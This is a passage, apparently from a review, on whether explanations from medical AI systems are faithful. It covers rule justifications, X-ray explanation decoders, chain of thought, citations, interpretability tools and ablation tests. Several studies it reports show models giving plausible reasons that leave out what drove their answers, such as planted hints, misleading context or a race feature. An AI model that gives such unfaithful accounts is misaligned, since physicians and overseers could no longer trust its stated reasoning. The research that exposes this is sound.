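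When Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he found that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. He also described a program that fitted 40 rules about bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule that linked alcoholism to one type of meningitis, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences.

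A justification like this helps a physician judge the rule, but it is less closely tied to the answer than the trace is. MYCIN did not use justifications to reach its conclusions, so attaching a false one to every rule would not have changed them. Clancey gives a real example of a false justification, in which medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Researchers have discredited this account, but it is easy to remember and leads students to the right diagnosis. An explanation that repeated it would be plausible and would usually accompany a correct answer, but it would be medically wrong.

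In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, published ten years after his original article, Clancey (1993) no longer regarded a justification as objective proof that a rule was correct. He preferred to call it a design rationale, which should record how the previous version fell short in use. He also accepted that people could find any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances changed.

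*Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (Cawsey, Webber and Jones, 1997) describes QxQ, a prototype that explained the results of probability calculations in words. For example, it supported a recommendation to compress a patient's legs by stating that deep vein thrombosis, a leg clot that can travel to the lung, was more likely without this treatment than with it. The probabilities came from the model that had made the recommendation, but QxQ's designers had copied its patterns of argument from published analyses they considered persuasive. The program selected the patterns that made the best case for the result. If one of the probabilities had been wrong, QxQ would still have argued persuasively from it. The physician could have checked the number, but she would have had to look for opposing arguments herself.

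### Learning from radiologists' sentences

A neural network that reads X-rays has no written rules to show a physician. One alternative is to collect explanations that people have written and train a model to produce similar ones. Camburu and colleagues made this approach popular in 2018 with e-SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs on everyday subjects. For each pair, a person had explained why the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "a man is asleep on a bench" contradicts "a man is running" because nobody can do both at once. A model trained on this collection learns to give both the relationship and an explanation that resembles a human one. However, the explanation may give a person's reason for choosing the answer when the model chose it for a different reason.

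Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) applied this method to medical images in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*. They searched 227,827 existing X-ray reports for sentences that already contained an explanation, rather than asking radiologists to write new ones. Phrases such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for" often mark a sentence in which a radiologist explains a diagnosis by something visible on the image. A program then identified the findings in each sentence, and 12 rules determined which was the diagnosis and which was the evidence. The resulting dataset, MIMIC-NLE, contains 38,003 explanations matched to X-rays. One of the researchers checked 100 of them and judged 92 correct.

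The system that they trained on these sentences works in three steps:

1. An image encoder converts the X-ray into numbers. In the version that a clinician later rated highest, it divides the image into 49 regions and describes each with 1,024 numbers.
2. A classifier uses these numbers to mark each of ten findings as absent, uncertain or present.
3. For each diagnosis marked uncertain or present, a text decoder, which is a small language model, writes an explanation. It receives the numbers from the encoder, the full set of labels from the classifier and the name of the diagnosis it has to explain.

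We can write the third step as e = D(x, Y, p), where e is the explanation, D the decoder, x the image in numbers, Y the set of labels and p the diagnosis. During training, p was always correct, so the decoder learned what radiologists write about an image when the diagnosis is right. In use, p comes from the classifier and may be wrong. When it is, the decoder still writes the kind of sentence a radiologist would have written if p were correct, because none of its training examples reject the diagnosis.

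Suppose the classifier marks the breathless man's X-ray as pneumonia. The decoder might write, "Opacity at the right base is worrisome for pneumonia." If we change p to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but keep the same image, it might write that the opacity is compatible with atelectasis. Both sentences are fluent and correctly describe the patch. The decoder can't mention his knee, because the researchers had removed sentences about patients' histories, which a model could not have inferred from the image. The system could never give the right answer, since pulmonary embolism is not among its diagnoses.

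Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built a later version of this system for an experiment with clinicians, described in *Fool Me Once?*. For one X-ray, it wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lung), yet three radiologists rated the medical correctness of its explanations highly. For another, it wrongly suggested atelectasis, and its explanations got poor ratings. So a wrong label sometimes leads to an explanation with visible mistakes, but a physician cannot count on that. The 2022 paper does not estimate how often it happens, because the researchers scored explanations only when the diagnosis was correct.

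Even then, an explanation may owe little to the image. About 77% of the explanations in MIMIC-NLE cite a lung opacity, the general term for a cloudy patch, so a decoder can often name the right evidence without looking closely. Kayser and colleagues compared three versions of their system. The one that most often named the same evidence as the radiologist, in 78% of cases, tended to write generic sentences about opacities. A clinician who rated explanations for 50 X-rays from 1 to 5 gave it the lowest average, 2.6. (The radiologists' own sentences averaged only 3.2, partly because the clinician disagreed with them about some images.)

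*WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) argues that training on human explanations makes a system's explanations plausible but not faithful. This is clearest when the system is wrong, because radiologists explain their own diagnoses, and no such explanation exists for a diagnosis that no radiologist would have made. Researchers could ask people to write explanations for a classifier's mistakes, but they would have to do so again for every new classifier, because each makes different mistakes.

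WeNLEX, a system developed by Rio-Torto and colleagues, tests its explanations on the classifier during training. A second program generates an X-ray image from each explanation, and the classifier is run on that image. The explanations are then adjusted until the generated images produce internal values in the classifier close to those for the original X-ray and lead to the same diagnosis, even if that diagnosis was wrong. WeNLEX still needs human examples to make its sentences sound medical, but as few as five per diagnosis are enough. The researchers report good results on several measures of faithfulness.

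This ties the words to the answer more closely than imitation alone does, but the classifier could still return the right label when the explanation cites the wrong evidence, because the drawing program may add the usual signs of pneumonia if the explanation contains the word "pneumonia". Comparing the internal numbers makes this less likely, though it may not prevent it. The human examples also limit what the system can write. If the classifier relied on a mark that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays, a faithful explanation would have to mention the mark. Radiologists don't give such marks as reasons, and the training discourages sentences that differ too much from theirs.

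### Writing the reasoning out

A large language model needs no separate decoder to put its reasons into words. At first, users had to ask it for a chain of thought. Savage and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that told GPT-4 to imitate specific kinds of clinical reasoning, such as narrowing down a differential diagnosis or updating probabilities as findings came in. They found that it could do this without losing accuracy, and they hoped that physicians could judge an answer by reading the reasoning.

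In the breathless man's case, a prompt that asks for probabilities might produce the earlier calculation, showing too low a number for the swollen calf. A physician who knows that a swollen calf is a stronger sign of a clot could correct the number and see the diagnosis change. This is an advantage over an answer without reasons. But the model may not base its answer on the calculation it writes. It could write the correct numbers and still answer "pneumonia", or write a low number for the calf because the rest of the text was already leading towards pneumonia.

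Mistakes in a chain of thought also tend to spread, because the model builds on its own text. If it writes early on that a clot never causes fever, the rest of its reasoning may follow logically from that false claim, and the physician will find the error only if she checks the medicine as well as the logic.

Newer reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write a chain of thought without being asked. Developers train them partly on problems whose answers a program can check, reinforcing the reasoning that led to correct answers. This does not by itself encourage reasoning that people can follow, or that mentions everything that influenced the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that an early version of its R1 model mixed languages in its reasoning, so the company added training to make the text readable.

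Physicians often don't see this text. OpenAI has hidden o1's full chain of thought since the model's release and shows users a summary instead. Google and Anthropic also introduced summaries for some of their reasoning models in 2025. DeepSeek's R1 shows its reasoning in full. Whoever runs an open-weight model, one that its developer has published for download, can generally read all of its output, and this includes R1 and 2026 releases. The software a hospital builds around the model may still hide the reasoning from physicians.

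A summary of the reasoning can leave out further information. Suppose the full reasoning about the breathless man mentions the "chest infection pathway" heading twice, but the summary includes only the fever, cough and patch. The summary would be unfaithful even if the full reasoning was faithful. A hospital that wants to investigate wrong answers should therefore ask the developer whether it can get the full reasoning.

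### Before or after the answer

It matters whether a language model writes its reasons before or after its answer, because it can use only text that already exists. If the answer comes first, the model chooses it based on the patient's record, then chooses the reasons based on both the record and the answer. The reasons therefore cannot have produced the answer. They may still correctly describe what did, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. The same is true of MIMIC-NLE's decoder, which writes only after the classifier has finished.

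When a physician reads the answer "pneumonia" and types "Why?", a language model writes new text that fits the conversation so far, whereas MYCIN answered such questions from its record of the case. Some systems discard the chain of thought once the answer is complete, so the model may have to explain the answer without it.

If the reasons come first, the model chooses r with probability P(r | x) and then a with probability P(a | x, r). The reasons can now influence the answer, but they may not, because the answer also depends directly on x. Suppose the model answers "pneumonia" 95% of the time whenever the heading is in the record, whether it has just written about the fever or about the swollen calf. Then its reasons have no effect on the answer, even though they come before it.

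A developer could try to prevent this by hiding the record from the part of the system that gives the answer. Camburu and colleagues tried such a design with e-SNLI, in which one network wrote an explanation and another chose the answer from the explanation alone. *Fool Me Once?* credits them with introducing the idea of explaining before predicting and describes chain of thought as a form of natural-language explanation. In the e-SNLI design, the probability of the answer is P(a | r), so the reasons do produce the answer. But the heading might still lead the first network to write about the fever and leave out the calf, and the second would then correctly conclude "pneumonia" from a one-sided explanation. The physician would see what the final step relied on, but not why the explanation left out the calf.

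### Citing sources

Many systems now search for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system turns the physician's question into a search, selects passages from guidelines or journals and gives them to the language model with the patient's record. The model then writes an answer with citations. Atakishiyev and colleagues summarise an earlier review that counts both retrieval-augmented generation and chain of thought as ways to explain a model's output.

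The physician can then check whether the cited source exists, supports the sentence that cites it, and applies to patients like hers. If the system claims that a clot in the lung never causes fever, she will probably find that the cited guideline contains no such statement. A citation can be as useful as one of MYCIN's printed rules for catching false medical claims.

A citation is less useful when the system has weighed true facts badly. MYCIN applied the rule it printed, and the rule included a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. A language model receives a passage as additional input text, and a citation does not show how much the passage influenced the answer, if at all. Some systems write the answer first and then look for sources that match its sentences, so even accurate citations had no part in producing the diagnosis.

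The search can also favour one diagnosis from the start. If the system searches for "fever, cough, opacity at the lung base", it will probably find guidelines on pneumonia. It can then state, with correct citations, that pneumonia causes all three. The physician cannot tell from the list of sources that the system never searched for a recent operation or a swollen calf.

A system can also retrieve information from other patients' reports. Rio-Torto and colleagues describe a system by Hamza and colleagues that explains X-rays using a network of medical relationships extracted from radiology reports. For each new image, the system retrieves the closest entries in the network and gives them to a language model together with the classifier's predictions. It had the best results on MIMIC-NLE at the time, but Rio-Torto and colleagues make the same objection to it because it was still trained to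 match human explanations. The entries reflect what radiologists have usually linked to a finding, so they cannot show whether this classifier made the same link.

A physician who suspects a clot can partly make up for this by asking the system to also retrieve the guidance on pulmonary embolism.

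## Explanations drawn from the model's inner workings or its record of errors

A chain of thought and a list of citations both come from the system whose answer is in doubt. A physician could instead rely on an outside investigator, usually a researcher or the developer, who examines the system and describes the finding in words. The investigator can study the model's internal activity while it works on one case, an approach that Atakishiyev and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability. The investigator can also collect the model's errors over many cases, without examining its internal activity, and describe what those cases have in common.

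### Finding a concept in the numbers

As a language model works through a text, it represents each word as long lists of numbers called activations. A single number in such a list is hard to interpret because it plays a part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's internal activity. A feature is a fixed combination of numbers that becomes strong when the text concerns one concept, such as pregnancy. An activation h is then roughly a sum of features,

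h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ,

where each d is the direction of one feature and each z is its strength. For any one word, almost all the strengths are zero.

A common way to find features is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation from only a few directions. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the directions need not mean anything to people. A person or another language model has to label each feature afterwards by reading the passages in which it is strongest and writing a phrase that covers them.

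A feature's label depends on which passages the labeller reads. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked up a feature in Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google, and found the label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In hospital discharge summaries, the same feature responded to heart valve replacements. Another feature, whose label was about highway development, responded to words such as "bypass". They had a language model relabel the features from clinical text, and a hospital would need to do the same before showing such labels to physicians.

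Even a good label shows only what a feature occurs with. To test whether the model's answer depends on the feature, researchers suppress it and let the model finish its calculation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

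### The pregnant patient

In a medical example from the same paper, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The researchers asked the model which one other symptom it would ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, and the next was protein in the urine. The prompt doesn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, but both answers are signs of it.

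Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features strengthened which others. The features for the woman's pregnancy and symptoms activated a group of features for preeclampsia. That group then activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia, including the two the model was most likely to name. A weaker group of features represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can cause similar pain.

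The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for its symptoms weakened, and the model's most likely question changed to whether she had lost her appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. So the model's answer depended on an internal representation of preeclampsia. The model also named preeclampsia in the rationale it wrote after its answer, and in this case the experiment supports that part.

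The graph also shows roughly how heavily each finding counted. Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. If a similar graph for the breathless man showed a strong connection from his fever to pneumonia and almost none from his swollen calf to a clot, his physician would know that the system had read about the calf but given it little weight.

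In another of the paper's examples, the graph gave less support to the model's written reasons. A man of 45 had fatigue, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model chose to ask about chest pain. Its rationale cited heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, in which the heart suddenly receives too little blood. But his symptoms gave only weak input to the features for acute coronary syndrome. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or had been influenced by the danger of one of them.

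These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that the preeclampsia example is a single brief case study. They drew the graph from a replacement model with 30 million features, which only approximates the original, and grouped the features by hand. The suppression experiment is stronger evidence because they ran it on the original model, though it tested only one part of the graph. Because the model's question was sensible, the example only shows how an investigator might trace an error.

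### A cue that nobody can delete

If the physician suspects the heading "chest infection pathway", she can delete it and ask the model again, which is much easier than looking for the heading's feature. Looking inside the model is more useful when a cue is spread through the notes, as race is. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature in each of two Gemma 2 models that partly predicted whether a patient was Black, although only 4.3% of the discharge summaries they used mentioned the patient's race. Given one summary from a Black patient and one from a white patient, the feature would be stronger for the Black patient 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger, compared with 50% by chance.

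The feature responded to the words "African American" and, in the smaller model, to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

To see whether the feature affected the models' answers, the researchers artificially strengthened it while the models read 500 hospital summaries. They asked each model to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent and give its reasoning. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening features for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the written reasoning mentioned race. In one example, the smaller model stated that the patient was African American, answered "yes", and gave stress,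 anxiety and psychiatric medication as its reasons.

Race alone may not have caused the change. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with police, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly. Either way, the models' written reasons left out what the researchers had changed.

Ahsan and Wallace then tried to remove the bias by switching off race features. This helped when they asked for invented patients. The smaller model made 88% of its invented cocaine users Black. Switching off one feature reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%.

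In more realistic tasks, the models had to judge a patient's risk of a condition from hospital notes, or decide whether to give pain medication. The researchers wrote the patient's race into otherwise identical cases and found a statistically significant difference in all five comparisons. Switching off seven to nine race features changed the models' preference for "yes" or "no" by at most 2.9%. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five comparisons but overcorrected in the fifth. Race may be mixed up with many clinical concepts in real notes, so that no small set of features contains it. If an investigator switches off a suspicious feature and the answer stays the same, the model may still be using the cue through other features.

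### Following a misleading note through the reasoning

A hospital that uses a closed model cannot inspect the model's features, but if the chain of thought is visible, an investigator can run experiments on that text. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) did so in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* to find out how a false sentence in a patient's case leads to a wrong answer. Such sentences occur in practice, for example when clinicians copy an old diagnostic error from one progress note to the next until it looks like established history.

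The researchers added one sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions. One version of the sentence gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong option, and another only asserted that the wrong option was correct. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (R1-14B), gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4. The first two show their full reasoning, while GPT-5.4 shows only its answer and any accompanying explanation. For 1,153 of the questions, the researchers also checked whether the visible answer mentioned the added sentence.

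| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after false evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Answer did not mention the false evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Answer did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the false evidence did, and the models mentioned it less often in their answers. An assertion attributed to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the named option by 71 percentage points, but the same kind of assertion attributed to the patient raised it by only 4. An old diagnosis in the chart, which looks like another clinician's judgment, may therefore influence a system more than the patient's own account does.

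The two models with visible reasoning mentioned the added sentence much more often in their reasoning than in their answers. Linzmayer and Elhadad also studied 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B was misled by the sentence but did not mention it. They cut each chain at intervals of four sentences, attached the part before the cut to the same question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish the reasoning 30 times. If the model still reached the wrong option, the influence had to come from the partial reasoning it was given.

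After false evidence, the probability of the wrong option reached one half about 35% of the way through a typical chain of reasoning, compared with about 72% after a bare assertion. False evidence therefore seems to change the reasoning earlier than an assertion does. However, the researchers did not compare these results with ordinary reasoning, in which models may also settle on an answer late.

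The researchers also tested whether a second language model could spot the misled answers. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean cases, it caught 46% of the misled answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and 78% when it was also given a description of what to look for. It never caught more than 32% when it read the visible answers instead. The 78% is probably optimistic because the researchers developed the description from the same data. No physicians took part, so the study does not show how many misled answers a physician would catch.

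### Models that describe internal activity in sentences

Labelling features and tracing graphs takes hours of expert work, so researchers have trained models to describe internal activity directly in words. Pan and colleagues introduced the task in 2024 and called it LatentQA. They gave one model hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained a second model to answer questions about those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They knew the correct answers to train it on because they had written the instructions.

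Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and a task of predicting the words before or after a set of activations. The resulting models, called activation oracles, can answer questions about information that is missing from the text. One test used models that give hints about a secret word but never state it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that also looked inside the model. In another test, oracles helped to identify the subject of models' extra training, such as bad medical advice, from changes in the models' activations.

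None of these training tasks requires explaining why a model gave its answer. Li, Guo and colleagues came closer in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They ran experiments on a model, such as changing part of its input or its activations, and used the results to train models to predict those results in words. A model learned to explain its own computations better than a different model learned to explain them, even when the other model was more capable.

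The natural language autoencoder needs no correct answers from people. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a model together. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a few short phrases. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those phrases and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ. The closer ĥ comes to h, the larger the verbaliser's reward. The usual score is

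1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. According to Šekrst and Geld, the versions for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Developers have used these descriptions to investigate errors. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language. The descriptions suggested that it was treating one such user as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data with translated questions but untranslated answers. In another case, the descriptions suggested that a model had ignored a software tool's result and repeated its own earlier answer, and an attribution graph confirmed this.

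### How to catch a false description

A good reconstruction score doesn't prove that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly, just as a nickname can identify a person without being accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple classifiers applied directly to the activations were better at sorting them into categories.

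A describing model can also go wrong by inferring the nearby text from the activation and answering from that text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. If an oracle reports that the breathless man has a fever, it may only have recovered the word "fever" from his record, which doesn't show whether the fever affected the diagnosis. But recovering text cannot fully explain what such models do. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which three versions of a model, each with a different secret word, received the same text, and the descriptions differed for all three.

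The simplest way for an investigator to check a description of the breathless man's case is to compare it with his record, which would expose an invented symptom. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced such false claims by briefly rewarding the verbaliser for true statements and penalising it for false ones. When they did this throughout training, its descriptions became vague. Comparing a description with the record can check only its statements about the text.

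The investigator can also edit the description, reconstruct an activation from each version and add the difference to the model's activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a description of a model that was about to end a rhyming line with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", and the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In the man's case, the investigator could change "infection" to "clot" and see whether the diagnosis changed. A changed diagnosis would show that the activity affects the answer. It wouldn't prove that the original description was right because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the inserted change may simply act like a new instruction.

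The most useful check for a physician is whether a description can reveal that a particular cue caused an error. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They gave it 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to see whether the square had caused the error. A language model then judged the cause from the verbaliser's description alone.

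Better designs improved most of the abilities that Bazzani and Mossing measured, but not this one, which also did not improve with training beyond the first 100 of 500 rounds. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the cue. They also cite a study by Karvonen and others in which such descriptions were no better than the written exchange alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Deleting the heading and asking again is therefore still the better way to learn whether it caused the diagnosis of pneumonia.

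Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". A physician who took that phrase literally would trust the method's descriptions too much. According to Šekrst and Geld, Anthropic itself looks for themes that recur across descriptions and checks important findings by other methods.

None of these studies of features, attribution graphs or models that describe activations tested whether the findings help physicians judge an answer. The users so far have been researchers and developers.

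### Learning when a system tends to be wrong

A hospital can investigate a system's errors without access to the system's internal activity. The hospital needs only a large set of past cases, the system's answers and reliable final diagnoses. An investigator groups similar cases, looks for groups with unusually many errors and describes each of those groups in a sentence, such as "often misses a clot when the patient has had a recent operation".

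Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues found such a group in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). They studied a program that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. Given one X-ray with a collapsed lung and one without, the program gave the first a higher score 94% of the time if that patient had a drain, but only 77% if not. Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, because they may not have been treated yet. A physician can remember and use the rule that the program often misses a collapsed lung when there is no chest drain.

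Mozannar, Lee and colleagues developed a way to write and teach such rules automatically in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their program finds groups of similar cases in which people rely on an AI system too much or too little. A language model describes each group, compares the description with cases inside and outside the group, and revises it until it fits. For example, one rule might be to ignore the system on pictures of highways at night. In a training session, people practise on examples from each group and see how often they and the system are right.

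Laypeople who received this training became about 5 percentage points more accurate when they used the system to spot traffic lights in blurred pictures. The training did not clearly help people answer multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT. Without the training, advice on when to trust the system made people less accurate. David Sontag, the senior researcher, has suggested that physicians might one day take similar training before they use AI to make treatment decisions, but the experiments did not include physicians.

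Later medical work has mostly aimed to help developers. For example, *LADDER* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to suggest what misclassified images, including chest X-rays and mammograms, have in common so that developers can correct the classifier. It did not teach these descriptions to physicians or measure physicians' decisions. Pathologists have asked to know a tool's weak points, but that does not show that knowing them improves their diagnoses.

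Suppose that 10 of every 100 breathless patients have had a recent operation, and that the system is right for 4 of those 10 and for 81 of the other 90. A physician who follows every answer gets 85 diagnoses right. If she follows the rule and sets the system aside for the 10, and is right for 5 of them on her own, her total rises to 86. If she instead orders a scan for all 10 and then diagnoses 9 correctly, it rises to 90. In general, the gain is s(q − p), where s is the group's share of patients, p is the system's accuracy in that group and q is the physician's accuracy there when she works without the system. The rule lowers her accuracy if q is less than p.

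A rule can also help when the system never received a relevant fact. If the breathless man's operation is missing from his record, it can't appear in an explanation of the model's internal activity. But a physician who knows that the system often misses clots after surgery has a reason to ask him whether he has had an operation. The rule doesn't explain why the system makes the error. The cause could be missing records, badly weighed findings or a heading, and the developer would still have to find out which.

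Some apparent weak points will be due to chance. A system that is 80% accurate for every kind of patient will still get at least half the cases wrong in about 3 of every 100 groups of ten patients. An investigator therefore has to check each rule on new cases before teaching it to physicians, and check it again whenever the developer updates the model.

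## Tests of whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Most physicians who doubt a diagnosis have only the reasons that came with it, with no access to the model's internal activity and no tested list of its weak points. Without looking inside the model, researchers can change what it reads and ask again to test whether those reasons produced the diagnosis.

In an ablation test, researchers remove a finding that the explanation cites and ask the question again. If a cited fever helped produce the answer "pneumonia", removing it should make that answer less likely. If the answer stays just as likely, the explanation may cite something the model did not need. In a planted-hint test, researchers add a cue with no medical bearing on the case, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and an explanation that does not mention the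 cue is incomplete.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2023 work on general questions that made both tests well known. Turpin and colleagues arranged a prompt so that the right option was always in the same place. This cut accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models' explanations never mentioned the arrangement. Lanham and colleagues deleted or altered steps in models' written reasoning and found that the answer often stayed the same.

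### Removing the findings that an explanation cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests on three commercial models from 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam. For the ablation test, each model gave an answer and up to five reasons, quoting the words in the question that supported each reason. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked the question again. The replacements changed the answer only 10% of the time for ChatGPT, 12% for Claude and 11% for Gemini.

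*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes this as removing steps of the model's reasoning. The printed prompts show that the researchers removed findings from the question, so the test measures whether the model needed a finding and leaves the reasoning itself alone. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of the reasoning. Corrupting the chain of thought left accuracy largely unchanged in a group of models that included several small medical ones. (An unchanged average can still hide individual answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.)

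Afolabi and colleagues also looked at the direction of the changes:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers before any removal | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Wrong answers before any removal | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Removals that turned a right answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Removals that turned a wrong answer right | 31% | 14% | 22% |

Removing a cited finding typically changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For ChatGPT, a typical removal changed about five right answers to wrong ones (5% of 92) and two or three wrong answers to right ones (31% of 8), and accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. Afolabi and colleagues conclude from the higher percentages in the last row that removal helped more often than it hurt, and they treat this as likely evidence, though not proof, that the reasons were unfaithful.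 But the percentages in the last row are shares of the wrong answers, which numbered only 8, 14 and 11. The difference between the two rates is statistically significant only for ChatGPT.

### Why a finding can matter and still look unused

Medical vignettes often repeat information, which may partly explain the seemingly more damaging finding that about 90% of removals changed nothing. In the example that Afolabi and colleagues print, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and white blood cells with large bubbles full of microbes. The model diagnosed Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, and cited the infections. The researchers removed the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the model lost almost no information because the next sentence still mentions that he has been in hospital several times for "his bacterial infections".

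Different findings can also back each other up. In the breathless man's case, the earlier made-up numbers for the operation and the swollen calf gave odds of 1/20 × 5 × 8 = 2 in favour of a clot. Suppose he has also coughed up blood, which favours a clot by a factor of six and raises the odds to 12. A system that weighs everything correctly answers "pulmonary embolism" and cites all three findings. Now remove them one at a time:

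- Without the operation, the odds are 2.4.
- Without the calf, they are 1.5.
- Without the blood, they are 2.

If a system diagnoses pulmonary embolism from three findings and would change its answer only if any two were removed, a test that removes one finding at a time would show all three as unused, even if the system gave each the right weight. The stronger the evidence for a diagnosis, the less any single finding will seem to matter, so a low score on such a test cannot by itself show that a system invented its reasons afterwards.

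### The Causal Faithfulness Score

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, turned the ablation test into a score and applied it to six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed each concept's explicit mention from the question in turn and asked again. The Causal Faithfulness Score is

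(cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts).

Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. The notes on her mother mention lithium and a past alcohol problem. The question asks which further finding is most likely. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which occurs in DiGeorge syndrome, a disorder in which a piece of chromosome 22 is missing. The paper scores its five concepts as follows:

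| Cited concept | Answer after removal | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual face and palate | Unchanged | Unused |
| Heart defect | Changed | Causal |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed | Causal |

The score is 3/5, or 0.60. But two of the five concepts, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands, are conclusions that the model drew and do not appear in the printed vignette. If the researchers found nothing to remove, they asked the same question twice, and only chance could have changed the answer. If they instead removed the option "Low PTH" (parathyroid hormone), they took away the answer that the model had chosen. Without these two concepts, the score is 1/3.

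Even the heart defect may not have produced the answer. In a separate test, the researchers reworded the question three times, and GPT-4o-mini changed its answer after one rewording that kept the heart defect but described the baby's face more vaguely. Removing an irrelevant detail might therefore have changed the answer too.

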